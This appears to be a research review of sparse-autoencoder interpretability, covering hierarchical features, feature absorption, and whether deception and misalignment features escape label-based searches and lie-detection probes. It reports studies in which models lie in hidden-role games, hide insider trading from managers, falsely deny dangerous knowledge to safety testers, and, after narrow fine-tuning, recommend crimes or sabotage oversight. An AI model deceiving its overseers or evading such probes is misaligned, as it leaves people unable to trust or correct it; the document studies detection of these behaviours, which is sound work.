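Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether an ordinary SAE finds categories broader than ImageNet's classes. They studied DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and trained a separate SAE with 12,288 latents on each of its 40 layers.

Each latent was matched to the narrowest WordNet category that contains all the ImageNet classes that activate it. The latent's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that activate it. At layer 24, most latents responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. One responded to seven of ImageNet's bird classes, of which there are about 59, so its coverage was 0.119. Ninety latents at layer 36 responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1, meaning that they responded to every ImageNet class in a WordNet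 category. These categories include whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and the group that contains sharks and rays.

DINOv2 never saw those labels, so this is good evidence that some WordNet categories correspond to something in the pictures. But 90 latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, and small categories are much easier to cover completely. ImageNet has only two whale classes, grey whale and killer whale, whereas a dog latent would have to respond to every one of well over a hundred classes. If it also responded to a wolf, the shared category would become broader and the coverage would fall further. An animal latent that missed only elephants would fail too. The count therefore favours small categories and probably misses many broad latents that nearly match a category.

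The SAE's training data also influenced which categories it could find. Olson and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures without using the labels, but the labels had already determined which pictures were in the dataset. ImageNet includes so many dog breeds that an SAE can reduce its error much more by telling breeds apart than by telling hammers apart, so it will probably have narrower latents for dogs than for tools.

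### Building the tree into the autoencoder

Several groups have tried to design SAEs that learn a hierarchy of features. In 2025, Muchane and colleagues introduced H-SAE, in which each high-level latent has its own small group of lower-level ones. In 2026, Luo and colleagues trained several SAEs together and linked their latents into trees. Most such studies illustrate their hierarchies with selected examples and use their own measures, so it is hard to know whether any of these methods work better than an ordinary SAE.

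In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared them on the same terms. They began with seven requirements and illustrated most of these with examples from tennis. In the table, the parent is the broader latent of a linked pair and the child is the narrower one.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent corresponds to something a person can understand |
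| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than its parent, "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" all have to do with tennis |
| Activation implication | Whenever "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, one of its children often is too |
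| Conditional correlation | When a child is more strongly active, "tennis" is too |

Only the first three could apply to a printed taxonomy. The other four concern how the latents behave on actual pictures, and absorption would cause problems for these.

Grandien and colleagues deliberately include relations like that of a racket to tennis, where one thing belongs with another but isn't a kind of it, so their hierarchies are looser than a taxonomy. One hierarchy they found has a bird latent above a chicken latent, which has roosters, hens and eggs below it. Angels are also under birds, presumably because of the wings. Another hierarchy has a latent for "pool" with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it. These pictures look very different, but CLIP learned from captions, and the word "pool" appears in many of them.

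They trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents, on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that accepts images. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, they linked two latents if the broader one was active at least 90% of the time that the narrower one was, giving more weight to strong activations. The table shows the results for CLIP.

| Type of SAE | How it encourages a hierarchy | Latents in the hierarchy | Of these, at the third level or below |
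|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | It doesn't | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Separate groups of latents with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | Small dictionaries inside larger ones | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Reconstructions from the strongest 64 latents, the strongest 128 and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | Latents chosen one at a time to explain what is left over | 0 | 0 |
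| H-SAE | 361 parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have two levels. The ordinary TopK SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents were in the hierarchy, and child latents were generally more specific than their parents. But parents and children were seldom active together, and when they were, their activation strengths didn't match well.

Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many latents below the second level. Even there, specificity increased almost entirely between the first and second levels, and deeper latents were about as specific as those just above them. Some of the depth may also be repetition, since around 1,700 of its latents had an overlap of more than 0.5 with their most similar sibling, where 1 would mean that the two are always active together.

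The version with nested sizes, the kind Bussmann and colleagues used, had little absorption of the usual sort, but its child latents were more specific than their parents only about as often as chance would predict. This doesn't contradict the results on language models, because the first-letter test measures whether broad latents fail to fire on cases they should cover, not whether the dictionary forms an orderly series of levels. An SAE can evidently avoid most of those failures without arranging its latents from broad to specific.

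H-SAE shows this even more clearly. Its design guarantees that parents and children are active together, yet its children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, a sensible category, but its children had no clear connection with either, and the pictures that most activated one of them had nothing obvious in common. The problem seems to be more that many of the lower latents didn't represent anything coherent than that they were broader than their parents. Building a hierarchy into the design doesn't ensure that training will put broader features at the top.

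### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder kind of absorption, soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. On average, the strengths of parents and children rose together, but a substantial number of parents showed soft absorption in every type of SAE that had a hierarchy to measure. This looks like the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced with artificial data.

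Soft absorption can make a latent's activation strength a misleading sign of how clearly a concept is present. A weak activation of a "bird" latent might mean that the picture shows something only vaguely like a bird, or that it shows an obvious chicken and the chicken latent already represents most of the bird information. A researcher who ignored weak activations would miss the obvious chickens as well as the doubtful cases.

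Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing this may require less sparse SAEs. That would be a significant change, because SAEs rely on sparsity to make their latents easy to interpret.

The hierarchies are hard to compare with human ones, partly because specificity was measured with the MonoSemanticity score. The score is a reasonable guide to which of two categories is narrower, since the child scored higher than the parent in 94% of pairs in ImageNet's own hierarchy. But it doesn't identify the level people would choose when naming something.

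The rule for linking latents is more of a concern. If an elephant latent has completely absorbed "animal", it is never active at the same time as the animal latent, so the rule will not link them. The hierarchies therefore omit the worst cases of absorption, which could explain some of their shallowness. An SAE with latents at three levels might appear to have only two because the links are missing. The comparison can show that current SAEs rarely produce a deep hierarchy that behaves like one, but not how many levels their latents cover.

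### Does any of this match the basic level?

None of these studies tested whether an SAE's latents match the basic level, at which people usually name things. Pach and colleagues compared latents with biological ranks, and Olson and colleagues compared them with WordNet categories, but neither scheme identifies the basic level. The WordNet examples also fall at different levels. "Whale" could well be basic, but "warship" is narrower than "ship", "woodwind instrument" lies between "flute" and "musical instrument", and English has no everyday word for sharks and rays together. Grandien and colleagues mostly found two levels, but showing that a middle level is special requires at least three.

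SAE latents may partly match basic-level categories. If the features of real things cluster as Rosch and colleagues found, a dictionary gains most by separating dogs from cats and chairs from tables. Some moderately sized SAEs might then have many basic-level latents. In a language model, the frequency of words like "dog" could add to the effect.

But a single dictionary size is unlikely to be right for everything. Training an SAE puts latents wherever they reduce the error most, which depends on what is common and varied in the data, so there is no reason to expect the same level in every subject. The same dictionary could easily have latents for individual dog breeds but only for cars and tools in general. It would then resemble Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts more than Rosch's students, with narrow categories in the subjects most common in its training data and broad ones elsewhere.

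Researchers could test this question directly by training SAEs of many sizes on the same activations. Wang and Cottrell's list of 308 basic-level categories covers ImageNet, so they could count how many latents at each size fit a basic category better than the broader and narrower categories around it. If the count peaked at similar sizes for animals, tools and vehicles, that would be some evidence that the basic level is more than a human convenience. If the peaks were far apart, the level of a latent would mostly reflect how many of the dictionary's latents happened to cover its subject.

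## Can a safety-relevant feature be missed because it is narrower than the labels?

Bluffing in a card game is deception, and so is telling a safety tester that you don't know how to build a weapon when you do. A language model might represent these as two separate features with little in common. Someone who searched the model for "deception" could find the bluffing feature, stop there, and miss the other one.

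### Four ways to miss a feature

Suppose a chatbot tells users that their wrong answers are right, although its activations show that it has worked out the correct answer. This narrow kind of deception is called sycophantic lying. Even if the model represents it as a distinct feature, researchers with an SAE and a list of safety labels could miss it in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
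|---|---|---|
| No unit isolates the feature | The information is spread over latents for agreement, praise, expertise and so on | A probe detects sycophantic lies, but no single latent does nearly as well |
| A unit isolates it but has the wrong description | The latent's description is "polite agreement" | One latent separates the lies from honest agreement when researchers test every latent and ignore the descriptions |
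| A broad unit stays silent on it | A latent for lying is active on other lies but not on these, because of feature absorption | The broad latent works elsewhere, and a narrower latent supplies the missing information here |
| The label set has no word for it | The list has "fraud" and "misinformation" but nothing closer | A unit matches well once researchers add the label |

All four tests need examples of both sycophantic lies and honest answers, so researchers have to suspect this kind of lie before they can find out why they missed it. The two sets also need to match closely, or a probe could succeed by detecting some other difference, such as whether users claim to be experts.

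If the probe fails as well, the model may have no such feature. The failure is weak evidence of this, because the probe may have been trained on the wrong layer or on too few examples.

### How broad are safety labels?

BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of questions and chatbot answers, sorts harmful answers into 14 categories, including "Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance". The industry consortium MLCommons uses 12 hazard categories in version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark, including violent crimes, hate and privacy. Most of these labels are at least as broad as "furniture", and some combine things that ordinary taxonomies would separate.

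Narrow latents match broad labels poorly. Suppose 1,000 answers are labeled "drugs and weapons", and 50 of them explain how to forge a prescription. A latent active on exactly those 50 has an intersection over union (IoU) of only 50/1,000, or 0.05, with the label. A search for the latent that best fits the label would pass over it, even though it perfectly detects answers that explain how to forge a prescription.

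Neither list has a category for a model that lies about itself. Both are meant to classify harmful content, and the sentence "I have no hidden goals" contains none, though it may be a lie depending on which model wrote it.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why annotators disagree about which answers are unsafe. They needed to know what in a text leads a particular annotator to call it unsafe, but existing datasets had only coarse categories. They therefore had a language model list every word or phrase in BeaverTails that was relevant to safety. They removed near-duplicates, grouped similar items and had the model name each group, which left 483 concepts. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" were grouped under "ammunition".

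The new concepts were detailed enough to be useful. For each annotator, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple rule that uses the concepts in a text to predict whether the annotator would label it "unsafe". For annotators that were language models, the rules were right more than 80% of the time. But someone still chose how detailed the list would be, and a stricter grouping would have kept bullets and gunpowder as separate concepts.

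They also deliberately limited the list to what is present in a text, such as a mention of a weapon, and left out judgements about whether it is harmful. This makes sense for comparing annotators, who may judge the same mention differently. It also means that the list, even with more topics added, could help someone name a latent for ammunition but not one for sycophantic lies, which rarely mention lying.

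### Does every concept get a latent?

Even with a perfect label, researchers can miss a feature if the SAE has no latent for it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them, despite having 34 million latents in total.

They also checked whether chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents, and compared this with how often each name appears in the training text. A concept had roughly an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was about 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of latents that are ever active. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such latents.

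An SAE with no latent for a borough may still reconstruct it from several broader latents, such as one for London and one for local government. But a researcher who looks at latents one at a time won't find the borough.

The rule is based on things with one-word names, whose frequency in a collection of text is easier to count than that of a behaviour like sycophantic lying. But many dangerous behaviours are probably rare in ordinary text, so devoting latents to them would do little to reduce a general-purpose SAE's training loss.

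### Training on safety data

Researchers can enlarge the dictionary or train it on text in which the concepts are less rare. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took the second approach, training SAEs on a small Qwen model using text about pornography, politics, violence and terror. They described 1,758 safety-related latents from five layers, including 309 in the pornography group.

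To find these latents, they took texts that contain a concept and had a language model rewrite each one without it, changing as little else as possible. A latent that is active on the original but not on the rewrite is probably related to the concept. This comparison is stricter than one with random text.

The number of latents they found depended heavily on how many could be active at once. The table shows the results for one part of layer 17. Every dictionary had 20,480 latents. The description score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

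| Latents active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | none |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no recognisable safety latents. Someone who chose an SAE by that measure might have concluded that the model had no features for violence or terror. The setting with 200 active latents also gave the most detailed breakdown of sexual content. The number of safety latents also depended on where the SAE was attached. With 200 active latents, an SAE trained on the layer's running total, to which each part of the layer adds its output, had 505 safety latents instead of 1,160.

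Even this detailed collection had gaps. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each. Three latents generally tracked how confidently the model identified a site as adult content. One responded to meaning and two to the form of the web address. But all three barely activated for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classed it as an adult site.

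They suggest that the model relied on features they hadn't found, or that it only weakly associates the site with explicit content. Absorption could also explain it, since such a famous site might have its own latent.

A latent can also be inactive because the model doesn't understand the concept. The relevant latents were active for an English request involving sexual exploitation, which the model refused. They were weak or absent for a harmful request in Hindi, and the model failed to respond safely. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model did not understand the concepts in Hindi. If so, the latents' low activity accurately reflected the model's lack of understanding and was useful evidence of a safety problem.

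The way researchers pick out safety latents can hide narrow ones as well. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Because safety data are scarce, they trained an SAE on general text first and then on pairs of responses in which one was preferred for safety. For each latent, they added up its activations on the preferred responses (*h*⁺) and on the rejected ones (*h*⁻), and calculated

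*s* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / (*h*⁺ + *h*⁻ + *C*)

where *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all latents. They sent the latents with the largest positive or negative scores to a language model, which rated their relevance to safety. Of 16,384 latents, 32 made the final list.

The constant *C* stops rarely active latents from getting extreme scores by chance, but it also pulls the scores of narrow latents toward zero. If *C* is 100, a broad latent with totals of 50 on preferred responses and 250 on rejected ones scores −200/400, or −0.5. A narrow latent with totals of 0 and 10 scores only −10/110, or about −0.09, even though it is active only on rejected responses.

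As expected, the top latent had a very broad description, covering content that promotes "harmful, explicit, or discriminatory" material. Its score was 0.59, and by the formula, a positive score means that the latent was more active on the *preferred* responses, which is odd for a detector of harmful content. Unless the paper omits a minus sign, the latent may respond to refusals that mention the harm, in which case its description would be wrong as well as broad.

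### Deception latents that stayed silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with deception-related descriptions respond when a model lies. They had language models play a hidden-role game in which a player can win by lying about which side they are on. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

For a Gemma model, they looked up GemmaScope latents with relevant descriptions. Those described as "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The results were similar for some examples from an earlier study, in which a model traded on inside information and hid this from its managers.

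They also tried to stop the lies by adjusting more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B that seemed relevant, but turning any one of them all the way down didn't make the model honest. Turning down a latent for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Turning down three latents together occasionally prevented a lie, but it made the model's answers much less coherent.

These results are preliminary because DeLeeuw and colleagues had no budget for computing and ran only a few trials with most models. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the results show how the models behave under that instruction, not how often they lie unprompted. The instruction matters less for the question of labels, because the models did state something false about their role, and latents with "deception" in their descriptions mostly failed to respond.

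### Why didn't they respond?

The simplest explanation is that the latents respond to text *about* deception. A latent described as "falsehoods in political speech" could easily have got that description from news reports about lying politicians. A player who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention falsehood. The latent would then be narrower than its description suggests, and the description would be misleading because nobody had tested it on actual lies.

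The secrecy latent fits this explanation, because the game's rules are full of hidden roles and secret loyalties. It might have been just as active if the model had played an honest role. Running the same game that way would test this. DeLeeuw and colleagues list further control conditions as future work.

Absorption is possible but less likely. It would require a latent for deception that normally responds to lies like these, and a narrower latent that covers lies in this kind of game. The study found neither. The GemmaScope dictionary had about 16,000 latents, so by the rule from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a concept would need to occur about once in 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Lies in hidden-role games are surely much rarer. Absorption would also need to have kept several latents with different descriptions from activating.

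The researchers may have looked at the wrong layer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes at two depths and found that the better depth depended on the kind of lie. A latent for these lies could exist in a layer that the SAE didn't cover.

Finally, deception may not have a single latent. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues argue that refusal and harmful compliance seem to depend on structure spread across the activations. The same may be true of lying, which would explain why changing one latent at a time had so little effect.

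Moustafa and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained probes on Gemma's ordinary activations and on the full set of SAE latents. Most of the probes scored close to chance on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, so similar scores there show little. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie are more informative. On four kinds, the probes on ordinary activations had AUROCs (another name for AUCs) of 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes on latents scored 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76. The SAE evidently kept most of the information about lying, although these scores don't show whether one latent or hundreds carried it.

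DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that when a Llama model responded to 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of latents differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. But the most useful latents for telling the two groups apart had descriptions such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may only have detected that one group contained trades. This is weak evidence about deception, since a response can make an illegal trade without lying to anyone.

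Misleading descriptions seem the most likely explanation for the silent latents, and the lack of any single deception latent is the most likely explanation for the failed attempts to stop the lies. Both explanations could be true. The missing experiment is a search through all the latents, whatever their descriptions, for any that separate lies from honest statements in the same game.

### Does a probe for one kind of lie detect others?

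Probes avoid the problem of descriptions because researchers train them on examples of lies, but the examples also have a level of granularity. A "deception probe" trained only on invented facts may detect only invented facts, not deception in general.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. It scored above 0.96 on much more complicated deception, such as hiding insider trading. Later probes have followed a similar approach. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight of them on role-play and notes that they differ mainly in their training data.

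Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications and tested them on four other situations. The table shows the AUROC of their simplest probe at two depths in a Mistral model. The last column is for a probe trained on the same situation, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | One fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through | Trained on the same situation, two thirds through |
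|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about dangerous science | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe did worse than chance. Its score of 0.13 means that it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive 87% of the time, so an alarm based on it would mostly have gone off for honest answers. The high scores in the last column show that the model represented something that separates the lies from the honest answers. The probe had learned the wrong thing for this situation, perhaps because false denials of dangerous knowledge resemble ordinary refusals.

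Training on lies of omission or exaggeration instead of the original lies helped in some situations and hurt in others. Training on a mixture of all three types was never the best choice.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a finer list of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies. They trained a probe for each kind and tested them all on ten datasets. A probe trained with generic instructions to be honest or deceptive averaged 0.689, and the best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they picked and scored the probes on the same data.

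A fairer test used artificial datasets, each with one known kind of deception. More specific labels helped on average. The probe for the kind in question beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the best three in only eight. The psychologist's list of lies used for the labels seems to contain more distinctions than the probes detect. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, white lies and two other kinds gave very similar scores, so these six labels may correspond to one distinction in the model. Only the probe for counterfeiting gave clearly different scores.

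Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both broad and narrow directions for truth. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, including the sycophantic lies, so there was a broad direction that the probes with narrower training sets had missed.

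They then removed the broad directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Some of these probes still detected one kind of falsehood but were close to chance on the others. The model can therefore represent both "deception" in general and particular kinds of lie, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two it represents.

Their explanation for which probes transfer uses a measure of similarity between two probe directions, **a** and **b**:

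**a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** · **b**ᵀΣ**b**)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how they vary together. This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, and it predicted transfer almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle between the directions). That is less surprising given that a probe trained on the test domain gets nearly everything right there, so any probe with closely correlated scores will also do well. But two directions can be far apart and still produce similar scores on real text, so a wide angle between two lie probes doesn't show that the model treats the lies as different things.

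Another caveat is that some of the sycophantic lies may have been mislabelled. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and maths questions, then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred another answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie. But it might be reasonable for a model to revise its answer when the user claims to have a doctorate. If some of the "lies" were sincere, a good lie detector should not have flagged them.

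A direction that detects lies may not be one the model uses. Ying and colleagues changed a model's activations along narrow truth directions and along a broad one. Most of the narrow changes slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the broad ones slightly reduced it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

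Much broader training data seem to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations covering 28 families of falsehoods, and the probes transferred well to several kinds of lie that were not in the training data. This is stronger evidence than the joint probe of Ying and colleagues, which was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on. It also suggests that the mixture in *Beyond Liars' Bench* did badly because it had only three kinds of lie and 1,000 examples. But Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as a statement that the model believes is false, so the label doesn't cover a model that misleads someone using only true statements.

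## Can a safety-relevant feature be missed because it is broader than the labels?

A dishonest adviser can do harm with advice about medicine, investments or car repairs. If a language model represents a similarly general willingness to do harm, the texts that reveal it may cover different subjects and share few words. Someone who sorted the texts by subject could read all of them and see only a few bad answers under each heading.

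Many lists of safety labels sort texts mainly by subject. *HarmProfile* (2026), for example, has 15 categories of harm, including weapons, self-harm, privacy and intellectual property, and 57 subcategories. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way whatever the subject, so it can appear in texts on different subjects and isn't simply a broader category that contains them.

Moving up the taxonomy to broader subject labels doesn't help much. If a latent is active on 1,000 sarcastic texts, 100 from each of ten subjects, and each subject has 1,000 texts, its IoU with any one subject is 100/1,900, or about 0.05. Merging all ten subjects into one label raises this only to 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. The label "sarcastic" would score 1, but only if it were in the label set.

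Automated descriptions can miss a disposition too. If the texts that most activate a latent for villainy all come from fan fiction, the model describing it may well label it "fan fiction".

### Comparing a model before and after

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave widely. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they trained it to write insecure code.

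Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They made nine misaligned copies of the model by training one on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The researchers put 44 questions of this sort to the original model and the copies, then ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose from the original to the copies.

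To find out which of the top 1,000 latents mattered, they steered the original model with each one by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The table gives their names for these latents and a second ranking that used examples from the training data instead of the 44 questions.

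| Latent | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

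The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original model answer like a comic-book villain, with a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better. The rise in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

Wang and colleagues needed several kinds of evidence to name the latent. The web texts that most activated it included a transcript of German airmen joking about their wartime attacks, a satirical history of Texas and a news report on an award for sexist remarks. These texts have no obvious subject in common, and the tokens with the strongest activations often weren't the offensive ones. In chats, the latent was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Wang and colleagues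 also studied the steered model's answers and the vocabulary closest to the latent's direction, which included "killing" and "executions".

They then tested more directly whether the latent represents a persona. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without morals, while others use a different excuse, such as historical research. The latent's peak activation separated the character-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result is more useful because it shows that "jailbreak" would have been too broad a description. A comparison with prompts that ask for a harmless character, such as a friendly pirate, would have shown whether the description also needs the word "toxic". The steered answers suggest that it does, since they were cruel and not just in character.

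### Would a search by label have found them?

A search by subject would almost certainly have failed, because none of the ten names mentions health, law, cars or programming, the subjects of the bad training data. A search for harms might have found the toxic persona latent, whose longer description begins with "toxic speech", but it might also have returned many other latents about toxic speech. Few people trying to find out why a model recommends bank robbery would search for understatement or scathing reviews.

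A smaller experiment in the same study is less favourable to the argument. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks and again compared it with the original. One latent they found was active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering with it made the model more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed. A search for "deception" would probably have found this latent. But the latent that most increased sabotage of safety oversight was one for descriptions of crimes, which are a much less obvious thing to search for.

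A matching description also doesn't guarantee that a latent has an effect, as DeLeeuw and colleagues found with Llama's deception latents. They chose latents by their descriptions and then tested their effects, the reverse of the order Wang and colleagues used.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in four open models. They shortlisted the 200 latents whose activation rose most in each comparison, then chose about 30 per model for steering by looking for descriptions of jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar qualities. Steering with about 20% of the chosen latents caused misalignment. In the three models with a reported comparison, the average misalignment rate was 2.2–4.6% for the chosen latents and at most 0.2% for random latents from the same shortlists.

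Descriptions were therefore a good guide once the researchers had a shortlist and were looking for tone and character instead of subjects. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed latents whose descriptions don't sound relevant. They would probably have passed over "miscellaneous fiction" and "first-person narrative", which Wang and colleagues found by steering with all 1,000 candidates. The poor results for random latents suggest that Vetter and colleagues missed few such latents within the shortlists.

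The same study provides the best evidence on topic labels. Vetter and colleagues took a million web documents, divided equally among 24 topics, and identified the 1,000 documents that most strongly activated each of 23 latents that cause misalignment. For some latents related to sarcasm and other rhetorical styles, no topic accounted for more than 10% of these documents. If a latent were unrelated to topic, each topic would account for about 4%, so even the best topic label would describe very little of what activates these latents.

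### When a description names the setting

Latents for villains and domination differed in that their top documents were concentrated in a few topics. Across all the latents, many of the documents were opinion posts or fan pages about fictional characters. A describing model that saw only fan pages could reasonably write "fictional villains", and a reader would have no reason to expect the latent to affect medical advice. Yet steering Gemma 3 with a latent for harmful jailbreak characters, whose top documents had the clearest villain theme, made 62% of its answers misaligned. When Vetter and colleagues trained the model on bad advice instead, the highest rate was 35%.

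*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned earlier, had already found that a neuron's description can change with the dataset. The sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to be about song titles in one dataset, followed a pattern unrelated to songs in Wikipedia, and suggested a third interpretation in a collection of books. Each description could be accurate for its own dataset and still miss what the examples from all three had in common, if anything.

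OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), has a clearer example. It examined the latents whose activation fell most in misaligned copies of GPT-4o. Based on web documents, GPT-5 described the latent with the largest fall as "instructional explanatory content". In chats, however, this latent was most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the assistant had explained anything. It was more active there than any other latent. Turning it up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned copies, and OpenAI renamed it the "assistant persona" latent.

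The original description was reasonable. The SAE was trained on the base version of GPT-4o, before the model's training as an assistant, and clear explanations may be the closest thing to an assistant in ordinary web text. GPT-5 described the positively steered answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice", which fits both names. But someone looking for latents that protect against misalignment would have had little reason to choose one labeled as instructional content.

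### Naming the trait first

Persona vectors avoid the problem of describing a latent afterwards. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises the method. A researcher writes a description of a trait, such as evil, and collects activations from the model with and without it. One way to produce the two groups is to instruct the model to be evil for some answers and kind for others. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

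**v** = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Subtracting a multiple of **v** from the activations can suppress the trait, and measuring activations along **v** can show whether further training is strengthening it. The researcher doesn't need to find the right latent among millions or guess what its top examples have in common. But someone has to think of the trait first, and a model could have troublesome dispositions that nobody has named. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* proposes searching for traits without defining them in advance, because models may have personas that human psychology wouldn't predict.

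The researcher's choice of word also determines how broad a concept the method looks for. Two groups of activations almost always have different averages, so the method would produce a vector even for an arbitrary combination such as "stingy and fond of opera". A vector for "evil" is therefore no evidence that the model has a single feature for evil. It could be the sum of narrower vectors for cruelty, dishonesty and contempt.

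### One broad feature or several?

Wang and colleagues' own results suggest several features of moderate breadth. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent did increase falsehoods. Different kinds of bad training data also raised the activation of different latents. For example, obviously wrong advice raised two of the sarcasm latents, and subtly wrong advice raised the understatement latent. No single latent reproduced the behaviour of any misaligned copy.

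In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets, producing 104 misaligned or potentially misaligned copies. They tested each copy for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. A single misalignment score from eight standard questions correlated strongly (0.84) with the average change in behaviour, but left 40.5% of the variation in the pattern of behaviours unexplained.

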